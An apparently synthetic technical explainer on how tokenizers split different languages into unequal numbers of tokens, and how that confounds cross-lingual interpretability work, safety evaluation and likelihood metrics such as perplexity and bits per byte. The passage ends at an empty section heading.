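# Unequal tokenization as a confound in comparing language models across languages: interpretability and safety evaluation

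## How tokenizers cut different languages into unequal numbers of tokens

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The same message usually takes more tokens in Hindi than in English, and in a few languages it takes more than ten times as many as in English.

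Unequal token counts matter to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes internally, and to safety evaluators, who test how it responds to dangerous or abusive requests. Both often want to know whether a model works the same way in, say, Thai as in English, and many of their measurements are scores per token, averages over tokens or readings at one particular token. If the Thai text has three times as many tokens as the English, these measurements can shift even when the model handles both languages alike. Token count is then a confound, a factor that varies with the thing under study, here the language, and whose effect on the measurement can be mistaken for an effect of the language itself.

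### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression algorithm, produces most of today's tokenizers. It builds a vocabulary from training text. Starting with single characters, it repeatedly counts every pair of adjacent tokens and merges the most common pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

For example, a training text might have ten words: "cat" five times, "hat" three times, and their Swahili equivalents, "paka" and "kofia", once each. The starting vocabulary holds the nine letters that occur, with room for three more tokens. The pair a+t occurs eight times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "at". Now c+at occurs five times and h+at three times, so the next two merges create "cat" and "hat", which fills the vocabulary. Each pair of letters in the Swahili words occurs only once, so the algorithm never joins any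 of them.

The tokenizer cuts new text by replaying its merges in the order it learned them, which gives every string exactly one segmentation, called its canonical tokenization. "Cat" and "hat" become one token each, while their Swahili equivalents, "paka" and "kofia", are split into nine single letters in all. Seven more merges would turn both Swahili words into single tokens, so nothing about Swahili itself makes it hard to compress. But the vocabulary had no room for those merges, and with a larger training text, the places they needed would go to the next most frequent English strings.

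Most real tokenizers start from bytes. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic, Arabic or Hebrew letter, three for a character of Chinese, Thai or Devanagari (the script of Hindi), and four for many emoji. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call this the encoding floor, the number of tokens a character takes when no merge covers it. Text in rare scripts stays close to this floor. With a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, their baseline tokenizer averaged 35 tokens for an English sentence and 309 for its translations into seven poorly covered languages, in scripts such as Tibetan and Ol Chiki. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that, across 33 languages and three tokenizers, such leftover bytes make up between 0.003% and 45% of all tokens, depending on the script.

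The other complication is pre-tokenization. Before any merging, a rule splits the text into chunks, usually at spaces, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries.

### Four ratios on one sentence

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists one short greeting in 20 languages, with token counts from the company's old and new tokenizers. Three of the versions illustrate the ratios used in the literature. Fertility is the number of tokens per word. The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its translation into a reference language, nearly always English. The byte premium is the same ratio with UTF-8 bytes counted instead of tokens, and the length premium uses characters.

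| | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17 | undefined | 17 |
| Characters | 82 | 34 | 87 |
| Bytes | 82 | 84 | 219 |
| Tokens, new tokenizer | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Tokens, old tokenizer | 27 | 34 | 90 |
| Fertility (new) | 1.41 | undefined | 1.82 |
| Token premium (new) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Token premium (old) | 1 | 1.26 | 3.33 |
| Byte premium | 1 | 1.02 | 2.67 |
| Length premium | 1 | 0.41 | 1.06 |

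The ratios are connected. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, split the byte premium into the length premium times the ratio of bytes per character in the two languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, does the same for tokens:

token premium = length premium × (tokens per character in the language ÷ tokens per character in English)

For the Hindi greeting this gives 1.06 × 1.22 = 1.29. For the Chinese one it gives 0.41 × 2.41 = 1.00, which matches English only because Chinese uses far fewer characters but far more tokens per character, and the two differences cancel. The byte premium does not depend on the tokenizer, so Hindi's stayed at 2.67 while its token premium fell from 3.33 to 1.29.

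Fertility (tokens per word) has no agreed value for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tibetan, which do not put spaces between words, so researchers use tokens per character instead (0.71 for the Chinese greeting, 0.29 for the English). Even in languages that use spaces, the words they separate are not comparable units. "Ice cream" is two words by spacing, while Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples and excludes fertility from its study.

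The same problem affects audits that divide one language's fertility by another's and call the result a premium. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) does this and reports a premium of 1.85 for Yorùbá with OpenAI's tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* (2026), which counts total tokens, reports 3.14 and cites 2.37 from another audit. The texts differ, which must explain some of the gap. But dividing by words also lowers the premium for any language that uses more words than English to convey the same content, and raises it for one that uses fewer.

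The length premium depends on whether combining marks, the signs that attach to a letter, are counted as characters. In the Hindi greeting, 24 of the 87 characters are marks. Leaving them out takes Hindi from slightly longer than English to 0.77 times its length. The byte premium avoids that ambiguity but still varies with the text. Arnett and colleagues put Burmese at 5.10 in their 2024 paper, compared with 3.51 in an earlier study.

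The token premium is the most useful of the four measures for the comparisons that follow, but it too depends on the sample. With OpenAI's current tokenizer, the greeting has a premium of 1.00 in Chinese and 1.29 in Hindi, while Serval found 1.26 and 1.61 on about 2,000 translated news sentences. The premium also divides by the English token count, so a tokenizer that splits English inefficiently looks fair. In Serval's count, the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models turned the English news sentences into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others, yet its French premium of 1.45 was in the middle of the range.

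### Premiums in current tokenizers

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, brought the inequality to wide notice. The tokenizer that GPT-4 then used took about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. The same year Ahia and colleagues tied the disparity to money, since companies charge by the token and limit the length of a conversation in tokens. Those tokenizers are now out of date. Serval's audit of September 2026 gives these token premiums:

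| Tokenizer | French | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3/V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Claude 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – | – |

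A premium depends on both the language and the tokenizer. Hindi sequences are 4.56 times as long as English ones in Qwen3, but only 1.34 times as long in Gemma 3. Two studies of the same pair of languages can therefore have confounds of very different sizes, which may be why a result fails to replicate on a second model.

Some less-resourced languages have higher premiums than those in the table. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, report premiums on OpenAI's tokenizer from 1.57 for Hindi to 13.7 for Santali among 25 languages of India. Premiums on the most even public tokenizer they know of, from the Indian company Sarvam, still range from 1.21 to 2.50. An earlier Sarvam tokenizer does well on the scripts it was built for but needs 6.7 to 11.8 times as many tokens as English for Santali and three languages in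 Arabic script, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). In Africa, Somide's per-word ratio for Amharic drops from 7.36 with OpenAI's tokenizer to 2.47 with Gemma 4's, while the ratio for N'Ko, a West African script, stays near 9 with both. European languages do better, with average fertilities from 1.23 for English to about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese, according to Ovcharov (2026) in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*.

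Newer models have not closed the gap. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3.5 tokenizes several languages better than Qwen3 did but still over-fragments non-Latin scripts. Sequences can also get longer from one generation to the next. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than their predecessors.

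### Why the counts differ

The result in the toy example depended on each language's share of the training text, and controlled experiments support this. Serval trained tokenizers on a fixed amount of English and French parliamentary text and varied only the mix. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with 25% French. Increasing the French share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by a further 2.3% and raised English ones by 3.8%. A modest share of French was therefore enough to remove most of the premium, at least for two related languages in one script.

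A larger vocabulary generally lets a tokenizer encode text in fewer tokens. Arimbur and colleagues' tokenizer beat OpenAI's on 50 of 204 languages with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and on 170 with 262,144. But languages don't gain equally, and Kim and Jung found that inequality between premiums tended to rise as they enlarged the vocabulary. At a fixed vocabulary size, giving more tokens to some languages leaves fewer for others. When Arimbur and colleagues tripled the training text for the 44 languages on which their tokenizer still lost to OpenAI's, it pulled ahead on 33 languages but fell behind on 8 where it had led, including Greek and Korean. How designers divide the vocabulary among languages can matter more than its size. Ovcharov shows that Llama 3.3, with a vocabulary of 128,000, splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces, while Qwen3, with 151,000, splits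 it into nine.

Spaces also affect token counts. Merges normally stop at spaces, so "of the" takes at least two tokens however common it is, and languages differ in how many spaces they use for the same content. Hindi and Marathi share a script, but when Arimbur and colleagues let late merges cross spaces, token counts fell by 14.2% for Hindi and 3.0% for Marathi. This is probably because Hindi writes its many small function words separately, while Marathi attaches them to the noun or verb.

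Some of the inequality comes from a rule that splits words at vowel signs. Most scripts of South and Southeast Asia are abugidas, in which a consonant letter carries a built-in vowel and an attached sign marks any other vowel. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, classes these signs as marks rather than letters. The pre-tokenization rule that OpenAI released with GPT-2 in 2019, which many developers have since reused, defines a word as a run of letters, so a vowel sign ends the word. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) traces the effects of this rule. The Nepali word for "Nepali" has three letters and three marks, and the rule splits it into six chunks. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so each chunk becomes at least one token and the word takes at least six, whatever the training text.

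For Nepali, this means that any tokenizer using the rule must average at least 4.67 tokens per word, compared with 1.14 if the rule accepts marks as parts of words. Regmi and colleagues first attributed their poor Nepali figures to a shortage of data, so they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%. Under the old rule, fertility (tokens per word) barely changed, from 4.84 to 4.76. With the one-character-class repair, it fell from 1.97 to 1.47. In tokenizer pairs for Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam, each old-rule version had a fertility within 2% of the predicted minimum. The repair raised English fertility by about 2%. The problem affects all 17 abugidas they checked. Arabic and Hebrew avoid it only because everyday text leaves out their vowel marks.

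In a census of the Hugging Face repository, Regmi and colleagues found a letters-only rule in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes later variants of the rule that let a mark start the next chunk and so split text less finely. Llama 3, for example, counts as letters-only but uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, fewer than the minimum possible under the original rule. OpenAI's current tokenizer and Qwen3.5 accept marks. Qwen3 does not, which probably explains part of its figure of 4.56 for Hindi. Accepting marks isn't sufficient by itself, however. DeepSeek-V3 does so and still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word because its training text contained too little Devanagari.

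### Tokenizers trained alike for 97 languages

Unequal amounts of training text do not fully explain why a multilingual tokenizer produces more tokens for some languages than for others. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 separate tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text per language, the same software and the same range of vocabulary sizes. They then counted the tokens each one produced on a shared set of translated sentences. The counts still varied widely, both for BPE and for Unigram, another tokenization algorithm. Scaling each language's training text by its byte premium made no difference.

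They then looked for what predicts a high token count. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the overlap between training and test text explained 24% of the variance between languages, the average length of the tokens in use explained 17%, and the proportion of spaces explained 16%. Together, the predictors explained only 30%.

Token counts correlated with overlap, but training on parallel text changed them by only about 1% for seven of the worst-off languages. This was a weak test, since parallel text did not significantly raise the overlap itself (p = 0.12). Enlarging the vocabulary for every language did not significantly change the spread between languages. Fitting a different vocabulary size to each language, so that all would reach the same token count, did reduce the differences. Allowing merges across spaces lowered both the counts and their spread. Even then, length premium and bytes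 per character still predicted which languages needed more tokens.

This result is consistent with Serval's. In a shared tokenizer, a large part of the premium comes from the mix of training text, which a designer can change. Another part comes from the language, its script and the way UTF-8 stores that script, and it would remain even with perfectly balanced training text. Arnett and colleagues trained no language models on their tokenizers, so their finding covers only token counts and does not show whether higher counts make a model worse.

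### Measurements that use the token as a unit

Perplexity and other likelihood scores often divide by the number of tokens in a text. Attribution methods score each input token's contribution to the output, so a word split into six tokens gets six scores. Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, requires a token position to copy from and one to copy to. Researchers also average a model's internal activations over the tokens of a text and use differences between such averages as directions that represent a concept such as harmfulness. A word split into more tokens weighs more in the average. Classifiers that screen messages for abuse may process only up to a set number of tokens, and a token limit on replies cuts off more of the content in languages that need more tokens to express it. A refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines,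 counts whole replies instead of tokens, but the model still receives each request as tokens.

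## Artifact, cause or marker: three roles unequal tokenization can play

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 65% of them in Hindi translation, and its tokenizer uses one more token per word in Hindi. The extra tokens could be connected to the 15-point gap in three ways:

- Artifact: language → token count → score. The model is equally good in both languages, but the test penalizes long sequences, for example by cutting off every answer after a fixed number of tokens.
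- Cause: language → token count → ability → score. Breaking words into fragments makes the model worse at Hindi, and the lower score is correct. Statisticians call a factor that passes on an effect in this way a mediator.
- Marker: scarce training text → token count, and also scarce training text → ability → score. A shortage of Hindi text leaves the language with few tokens in the vocabulary and the model with little to learn from. The fragments themselves do no harm.

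Unequal tokenization can play more than one of these roles in the same model. The roles are hard to separate because high fertility (many tokens per word) and little training data tend to occur in the same languages.

### What controlling for fertility does

The usual way to control for an unwanted factor, here fertility, is to estimate what the gap would be if both languages had the same value. Suppose a regression links each extra token per word to a loss of 10 points. The adjusted gap between English and Hindi is then 15 − 10 = 5 points.

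If unequal tokenization is an artifact, 5 points is the right answer. The other 10 points came from the limit on answer length, and raising that limit would restore them.

If fragmentation causes part of the gap, the adjustment removes a real effect. Hindi would lag by 5 points if the tokenizer treated both languages alike, which might interest a tokenizer designer. But people who use the model in Hindi still get answers 15 points worse, so a safety evaluator who reported a gap of 5 would understate the problem.

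If fertility is only a marker for the amount of training text, controlling for it again hides part of a real deficit. The regression would also make it look as if a better tokenizer could recover 10 points, even though it would recover none.

The data and the regression are the same in all three cases, so choosing the right adjustment requires knowing the mechanism or running an experiment. The same difficulty applies to claims that fertility drives sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

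### Cases that pull the roles apart

For a language that is absent from the training text, a high token count is mostly a marker, because the model would do badly with any tokenizer. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, came close to testing this. They trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers, and in their main comparison the models differed only in the tokenizer. The models were trained on text in 31 languages, but some of the tokenizers were built from text in many more. On 183 languages outside the models' training mix, these broader tokenizers made predictions worse in all four comparisons, by 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte (a prediction score measured per byte instead of per token, where lower is better). This is probably because they produced tokens that were rare in the models' training text, while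 a narrower tokenizer would have split the same text into more common letters and bytes.

Chinese is a different case because it has an unusual script but plenty of data, with the sixth-largest share of the models' training text. Yet leaving it out of the tokenizer's training text raised its bits per byte by 0.264, the largest rise among the 31 languages. A shortage of Chinese text in the models' training data can't explain that, so fragmentation must be a cause. Some of the rise isn't specific to Chinese, however, since tokenizers trained on fewer languages did somewhat worse across languages.

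Arabic gives a similar result on a smaller scale. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, either singly or in pairs with English. One of their tokenizers had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens for 419 languages, and another had the same number for only these five. After training on the same amount of Arabic text, the model with the five-language tokenizer predicted Arabic better than the model with the 419-language tokenizer, by 0.028 bits per byte.

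In the last case, one model is given the same string in two different segmentations. The language, meaning and training are the same, so a change in the model's answers must come from the segmentation. That rules out the marker explanation for the change, which is why researchers have run this comparison as an experiment.

### Fertility and accuracy in existing models

Most of the evidence linking token counts to poor performance is correlational. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For ten of the models and each of five subjects, it fitted a line predicting a language's accuracy from its fertility, the average number of tokens per word. All 50 lines slope downward. The slope is statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy is 8 to 18.5 percentage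 points lower for each additional token per word.

The result of 50 out of 50 is much weaker evidence than 50 independent tests would give, because the regressions all use the same languages and tokenizers tend to fragment the same ones. In 14 of the regressions, fertility explains less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy. On questions about global facts, no slope remains significant after the correction. The regressions also include no measure of training data, and Lundin and colleagues state that the slopes may reflect the tokenizer, a lack of data or both.

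The gap can shrink without a new tokenizer. Two of their models, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, come from the same base model and split text in the same way, but R1 was further trained to reason at length before answering. V3 scores 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scores 23 points lower. Fragmentation may still lower both models' scores, with reasoning offsetting some of the loss, but the size of the gap doesn't depend on token counts alone.

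*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, compared 24 tokenizers and looked for correlations with benchmark scores. In English, none of the 77 correlations was significant after correction, and controlling for model size weakened them further. However, English fertility ranged only from 1.42 to 1.67, which left little variation to test.

The result was clearer in a multilingual benchmark of seven models in 11 languages, where the best predictor of a language's score was the share of its words that the tokenizer leaves whole. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a score 5.7 points higher. Fertility was a weaker predictor and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065).

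Chiu then tried to account for training data, using two rough proxies because developers rarely publish their exact mix. The link with fertility weakened further when the control was the number of Wikipedia articles in each language (p = 0.14), but became highly significant when it was the share of the vocabulary in the language's script (p < 0.001). Because the result depends so much on the choice of control, it cannot settle whether fertility is a cause or a marker. The effect of the share of whole words held up better, though it fell to 4.3 points with the Wikipedia control. The 77 data points come from only 11 languages, and Chiu's statistical model treats each language's seven scores as unrelated, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

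Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which all use the same tokenizer. For every tenfold increase in size, the score rose by 34.9 points in English, where 64% of words are single tokens, and by 25.8 points in Hindi, where 4% are. The five sizes also share a training mix, so English and Hindi still differ in data as well as in tokenization, although Chiu calls this a controlled experiment.

A larger analysis, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), modeled the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. It found no average effect of fertility distinguishable from zero after controlling for script, language family, resource level and several other factors. On reasoning tasks, however, the effect typically varied by about 6 points from one model to another.

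The null result also does not show that fragmentation is harmless. The strongest predictor was how closely a model's internal activations for a language resemble its activations for English, and Von Rad and colleagues found that better tokenization raises a related measure of resemblance. If fragmentation does harm by making the activations less alike, then controlling for resemblance removes that harm from the estimate, which is the same error as in the Hindi example but with a different mediator.

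### Are some languages simply harder?

Languages might also differ in how hard they are to model, regardless of the tokenizer or the amount of text available. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that most gaps come from design choices rather than from the languages themselves. They list tokenization, text encoding, the amount of data and the sharing of a model's parameters among languages.

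Languages with many word forms are the main example. Cotterell and colleagues (2018) found that models did worse on these languages, but that the effect largely disappeared when they reduced words to their dictionary forms. Later studies in the survey attribute much of the remaining difference to segmentation, encoding and training set size.

Shani and colleagues report that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers normalize segmentation, encoding and exposure to data. This makes intrinsic difficulty less plausible as a general explanation, but it doesn't separate the three roles, because the studies reduced the gap in different ways. Some changed the unit of measurement, which removes an artifact but leaves the model as it was. Others changed the training, which can produce a model that works better for people who speak the language.

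### One string, two segmentations

With the toy vocabulary from earlier, a researcher could give a model the word "cat" as its canonical single token, as "c" and "at", or as three letters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, varied segmentation this way in 27 languages, on six tasks covering mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. They re-segmented everything except the system prompt, including the instructions and answer choices. In one condition they drew at random from all valid segmentations five times, and in another they split everything into single characters.

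| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative drop, random | Relative drop, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Earlier research found that models perform well on re-segmented English. Ghosh and Jyothi found that re-segmentation hurts performance more in many other languages. With Qwen3, splitting the text almost into single characters barely changed accuracy in English but reduced it much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

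They also conclude that models are more sensitive in languages with higher fragmentation. Their regressions are weaker support for this than they suggest, because each one compares questions within a single language. In English and Chinese, more fragmented questions were more likely to fail after re-segmentation, but the relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian.

A random segmentation is usually longer than the canonical one, so length might explain the losses. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. They report that the drop largely persists, but their figures support a weaker claim. Across the 24 languages they list, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points with slightly longer segmentations, compared with 6.5 points with unrestricted ones. The baseline scores indicate that both results come from the same model, Qwen3.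 The loss also varied widely by language, at 7.8 points for Hungarian and 0.1 for English. These results show that new token boundaries can lower accuracy even when length barely changes. They don't show how much of the rest of the 6.5-point drop comes from length, because a segmentation close to the canonical length probably also moves fewer boundaries.

These drops measure the effect of switching a model to an unfamiliar segmentation. The models were trained almost entirely on text in canonical form, so a random segmentation is unfamiliar as well as more fragmented. A model trained from the start on a language split into small pieces might handle those pieces well.

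Qwen3's normal tokenization of Gujarati is already close to single characters, and splitting the text fully into characters lowers its accuracy on one task only slightly, from 54.3% to 52.8%. Gemma 3 normally uses longer tokens, and the same change lowers its accuracy from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen3 loses less because it was trained on text already split almost this finely. That training may also be one reason it starts from a lower score, but so may its smaller size or a lack of Gujarati training text. Re-segmenting the text cannot show which of these is responsible.

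For the same reason, Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main analysis: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen3 already splits text in these languages almost as finely as it can, so there are few alternative segmentations to test. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations in Qwen3 and about 10<sup>60</sup> in Gemma 3, and many Armenian sentences have only one in Qwen3. All the languages except Armenian use scripts with vowel signs, and Qwen3's rule for splitting words at those signs is probably the cause. Llama does not officially support the nine languages, so only Gemma could be tested meaningfully. Including them would have made Qwen3 appear robust in the languages it fragments most.

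Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make a model less sensitive to segmentation by fine-tuning it on varied segmentations of 1,116 English questions, which they describe as an effective remedy. With 30 versions of each question, average accuracy across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly segmented text and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text. But fine-tuning on 30 identical canonical copies of each question also raised accuracy on random segmentations, to 73.7%, so the variety itself added only about one point. The relative drop from canonical to random text was 8.5% before fine-tuning on varied segmentations and 8.6% after.

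### Training the same model with different tokenizers

Researchers have to retrain a model with another tokenizer to measure the harm of a segmentation it has always used. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 models that use different existing tokenizers but share the same architecture, training data, training budget and initialization. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested these models in English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Farsi. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average, and by 3.4 to 8.0 points within a single language. Some of this difference may come from model size, because larger vocabularies need more parameters and the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

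So the choice of tokenizer affects a model's ability. The effect looks small compared with the 30-point gap between English and the African languages in Lundin and colleagues' tests, but the models, tasks and languages differ too much for a close comparison.

Fertility is a poor guide to this effect. Lopardo and colleagues compared the scores of 159 models in nine languages with 27 existing measures of tokenizer quality and one of their own. None of the measures predicted performance consistently across languages, tasks and groups of models, and combining them did not help. Even a researcher who knows that fragmentation is the cause therefore cannot reliably correct for it by subtracting an effect per token per word.

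Meister and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that, within a language, tokenizers with higher fertility tended to produce models with worse bits per byte. They could identify the better of two tokenizers 89% of the time by combining nine measures, computed separately for each language. The two groups may disagree because Meister and colleagues predicted how well models trained in a single setup predict text, while Lopardo and colleagues predicted scores on a wide range of tasks.

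Part of the harm arises because developers usually set the amount of training in tokens, so a model whose tokenizer cuts text more finely learns from less text. In von Rad and colleagues' experiment, the five-language tokenizer let models train on 20% to 48% more text for the same number of tokens. Its advantage in Arabic was 0.034 bits per byte at equal token counts and 0.028 at equal amounts of text, so most of it did not come from the extra text. The amount of text mattered more in Meister and colleagues' study, where only about three-fifths of the significant correlations between tokenizer measures and bits per byte remained after adjusting for it. A developer could offset the harm from seeing less text by training for longer, without changing the tokenizer.

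Giving a poorly served language more of the vocabulary can also worsen a model's predictions for that language. Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer whose training text favored the languages with the least text in the model's own training. Tamil received the largest share, and its bits per byte rose by 0.267, more than for any other language. The researchers suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn the added tokens. Their models normally went through the training text two or three times, and when they used enough text to avoid repetition, the increase for Tamil was about half as large. In all five pairs of tokenizers they tested, giving languages equal weight in the tokenizer's training text also made predictions worse, on average, for the 15 languages with the smallest shares. How much a language gains from longer tokens thus depends on how much text the model has to learn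 them from, and a single correction for fertility cannot account for that.

Meister and colleagues also report that language identity accounts for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte across all their models and languages. Differences in byte premium alone raise or lower the score for a whole language, so this figure doesn't mean that tokenization explains only 0.6% of the difference in ability between languages.

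Some differences between languages remain whichever tokenizer a model uses. Von Rad and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on the same number of tokens in that language plus an equal number in English. The added English helped most in French, made little difference in German and hurt performance in Arabic and Chinese. This order held for all four types of tokenizer they tried, so poor tokenization does not explain why English helps the languages that share its script more. Two languages with the same script as English and two with other scripts are too few to show that script is the reason. The researchers also trained each model only once.

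The tokenizer did change what happened inside the models. Von Rad and colleagues measured, at each layer, how often a sentence's activations were closest to those of its own translation. For English and German, this rate first reached 90% at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layer 10 with one built for just those two languages.

They also switched off the neurons most involved in recalling a fact in one language and measured the damage to recall of the same fact in the other. For English and Arabic, in the model with the 419-language tokenizer, this did 10% as much damage as switching off the second language's own neurons. In a model with a two-language tokenizer, it did 33% as much. An interpretability researcher who studied only the first model would correctly find that it stores Arabic and English facts largely separately, but that separation is partly a result of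 its tokenizer.

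## Perplexity, bits per byte and bits per character

Several of the experiments above scored models in bits per byte, one of a family of scores based on the probability a model gives to a text. Most of these scores divide by some measure of the text's length. The choice of divisor is mostly a matter of convenience when all the texts are in one language, but it can change which language scores best when the texts are in different languages.

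### From surprisal to a score

Before each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surprisal of the token that actually follows is minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs 3. Adding up the surprisals gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the whole text:

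I = −Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Splitting a word into more tokens does not by itself change this total. A word that the model predicts as one token with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives the pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, they add 1 bit and 2 bits, which is also 3 bits.

Total loss grows with the length of a text, so researchers usually report an average. The table lists the common averages for a text of n tokens, b bytes and c characters.

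| Score | Formula | Better when | Divisor varies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token NLL | I / n | lower | tokenizer and language |
| Perplexity | 2<sup>I/n</sup> | lower | tokenizer and language |
| Mean reciprocal rank | (1/n) Σ 1/rankᵢ | higher | tokenizer and language |
| Bits per byte | I / b | lower | script and language |
| Bits per character | I / c | lower | script and language |
| Bits per English character | I / c of the English translation | lower | neither |

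The names are not consistent across papers. For example, *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) uses "NLL" for the average per token, while other papers use it for the sum.

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that tokenization directly affects perplexity. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how the model ranks the tokens, not on the probabilities it assigns them. Each prediction scores 1 if the correct token was the model's first guess, 1/2 if it was the second, and so on, and the scores are then averaged.

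Anyone who knows the token and byte counts can convert perplexity to bits per byte. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ perplexity

Their widely used evaluation software also reports perplexity per word, which has the same drawback as fertility in languages written without spaces.

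### Sixty bits in three languages

Suppose a model gives an English sentence and its Hindi and Chinese translations the same probability, so that each takes 60 bits to encode. The lengths below are invented but plausible.

| | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tokens | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Characters | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Bytes | 100 | 260 | 90 |
| Bits per token | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
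| Perplexity | 8.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Bits per byte | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Bits per character | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Bits per English character | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model is equally good in all three languages, yet perplexity puts Hindi first and English last. Bits per byte also puts Hindi first, but Chinese last. Bits per character has English and Hindi level, with Chinese more than three times worse. Only the total and its rescaled version in the last row show a tie. (Whether translations ought to cost the same number of bits is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

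These distortions are large enough to hide a serious weakness. The model could need 150 bits to encode the Hindi sentence, two and a half times as many as for the English one, before its Hindi perplexity rose to the English value of 8. Bits per byte would not show Hindi as the weaker language until that sentence needed more than 156 bits. Bits per character has the opposite bias for Chinese, because the model would have to encode the Chinese sentence in only 18 bits to match its English score.

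Perplexity falls with finer segmentation because the later pieces of a word are easy to guess. In UTF-8, for instance, every Russian letter starts with one of the same two bytes, so a model that reads Russian byte by byte can predict every second token easily. Finer segmentation also inflates mean reciprocal rank. If the correct word is a single token and the model ranks it fourth, the score is 0.25. If the same word is split into three tokens, and the model ranks the first one fourth and the other two first, the average is (0.25 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.75, even though the model is no better at predicting the word.

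### Fifty models trained on the same sentences

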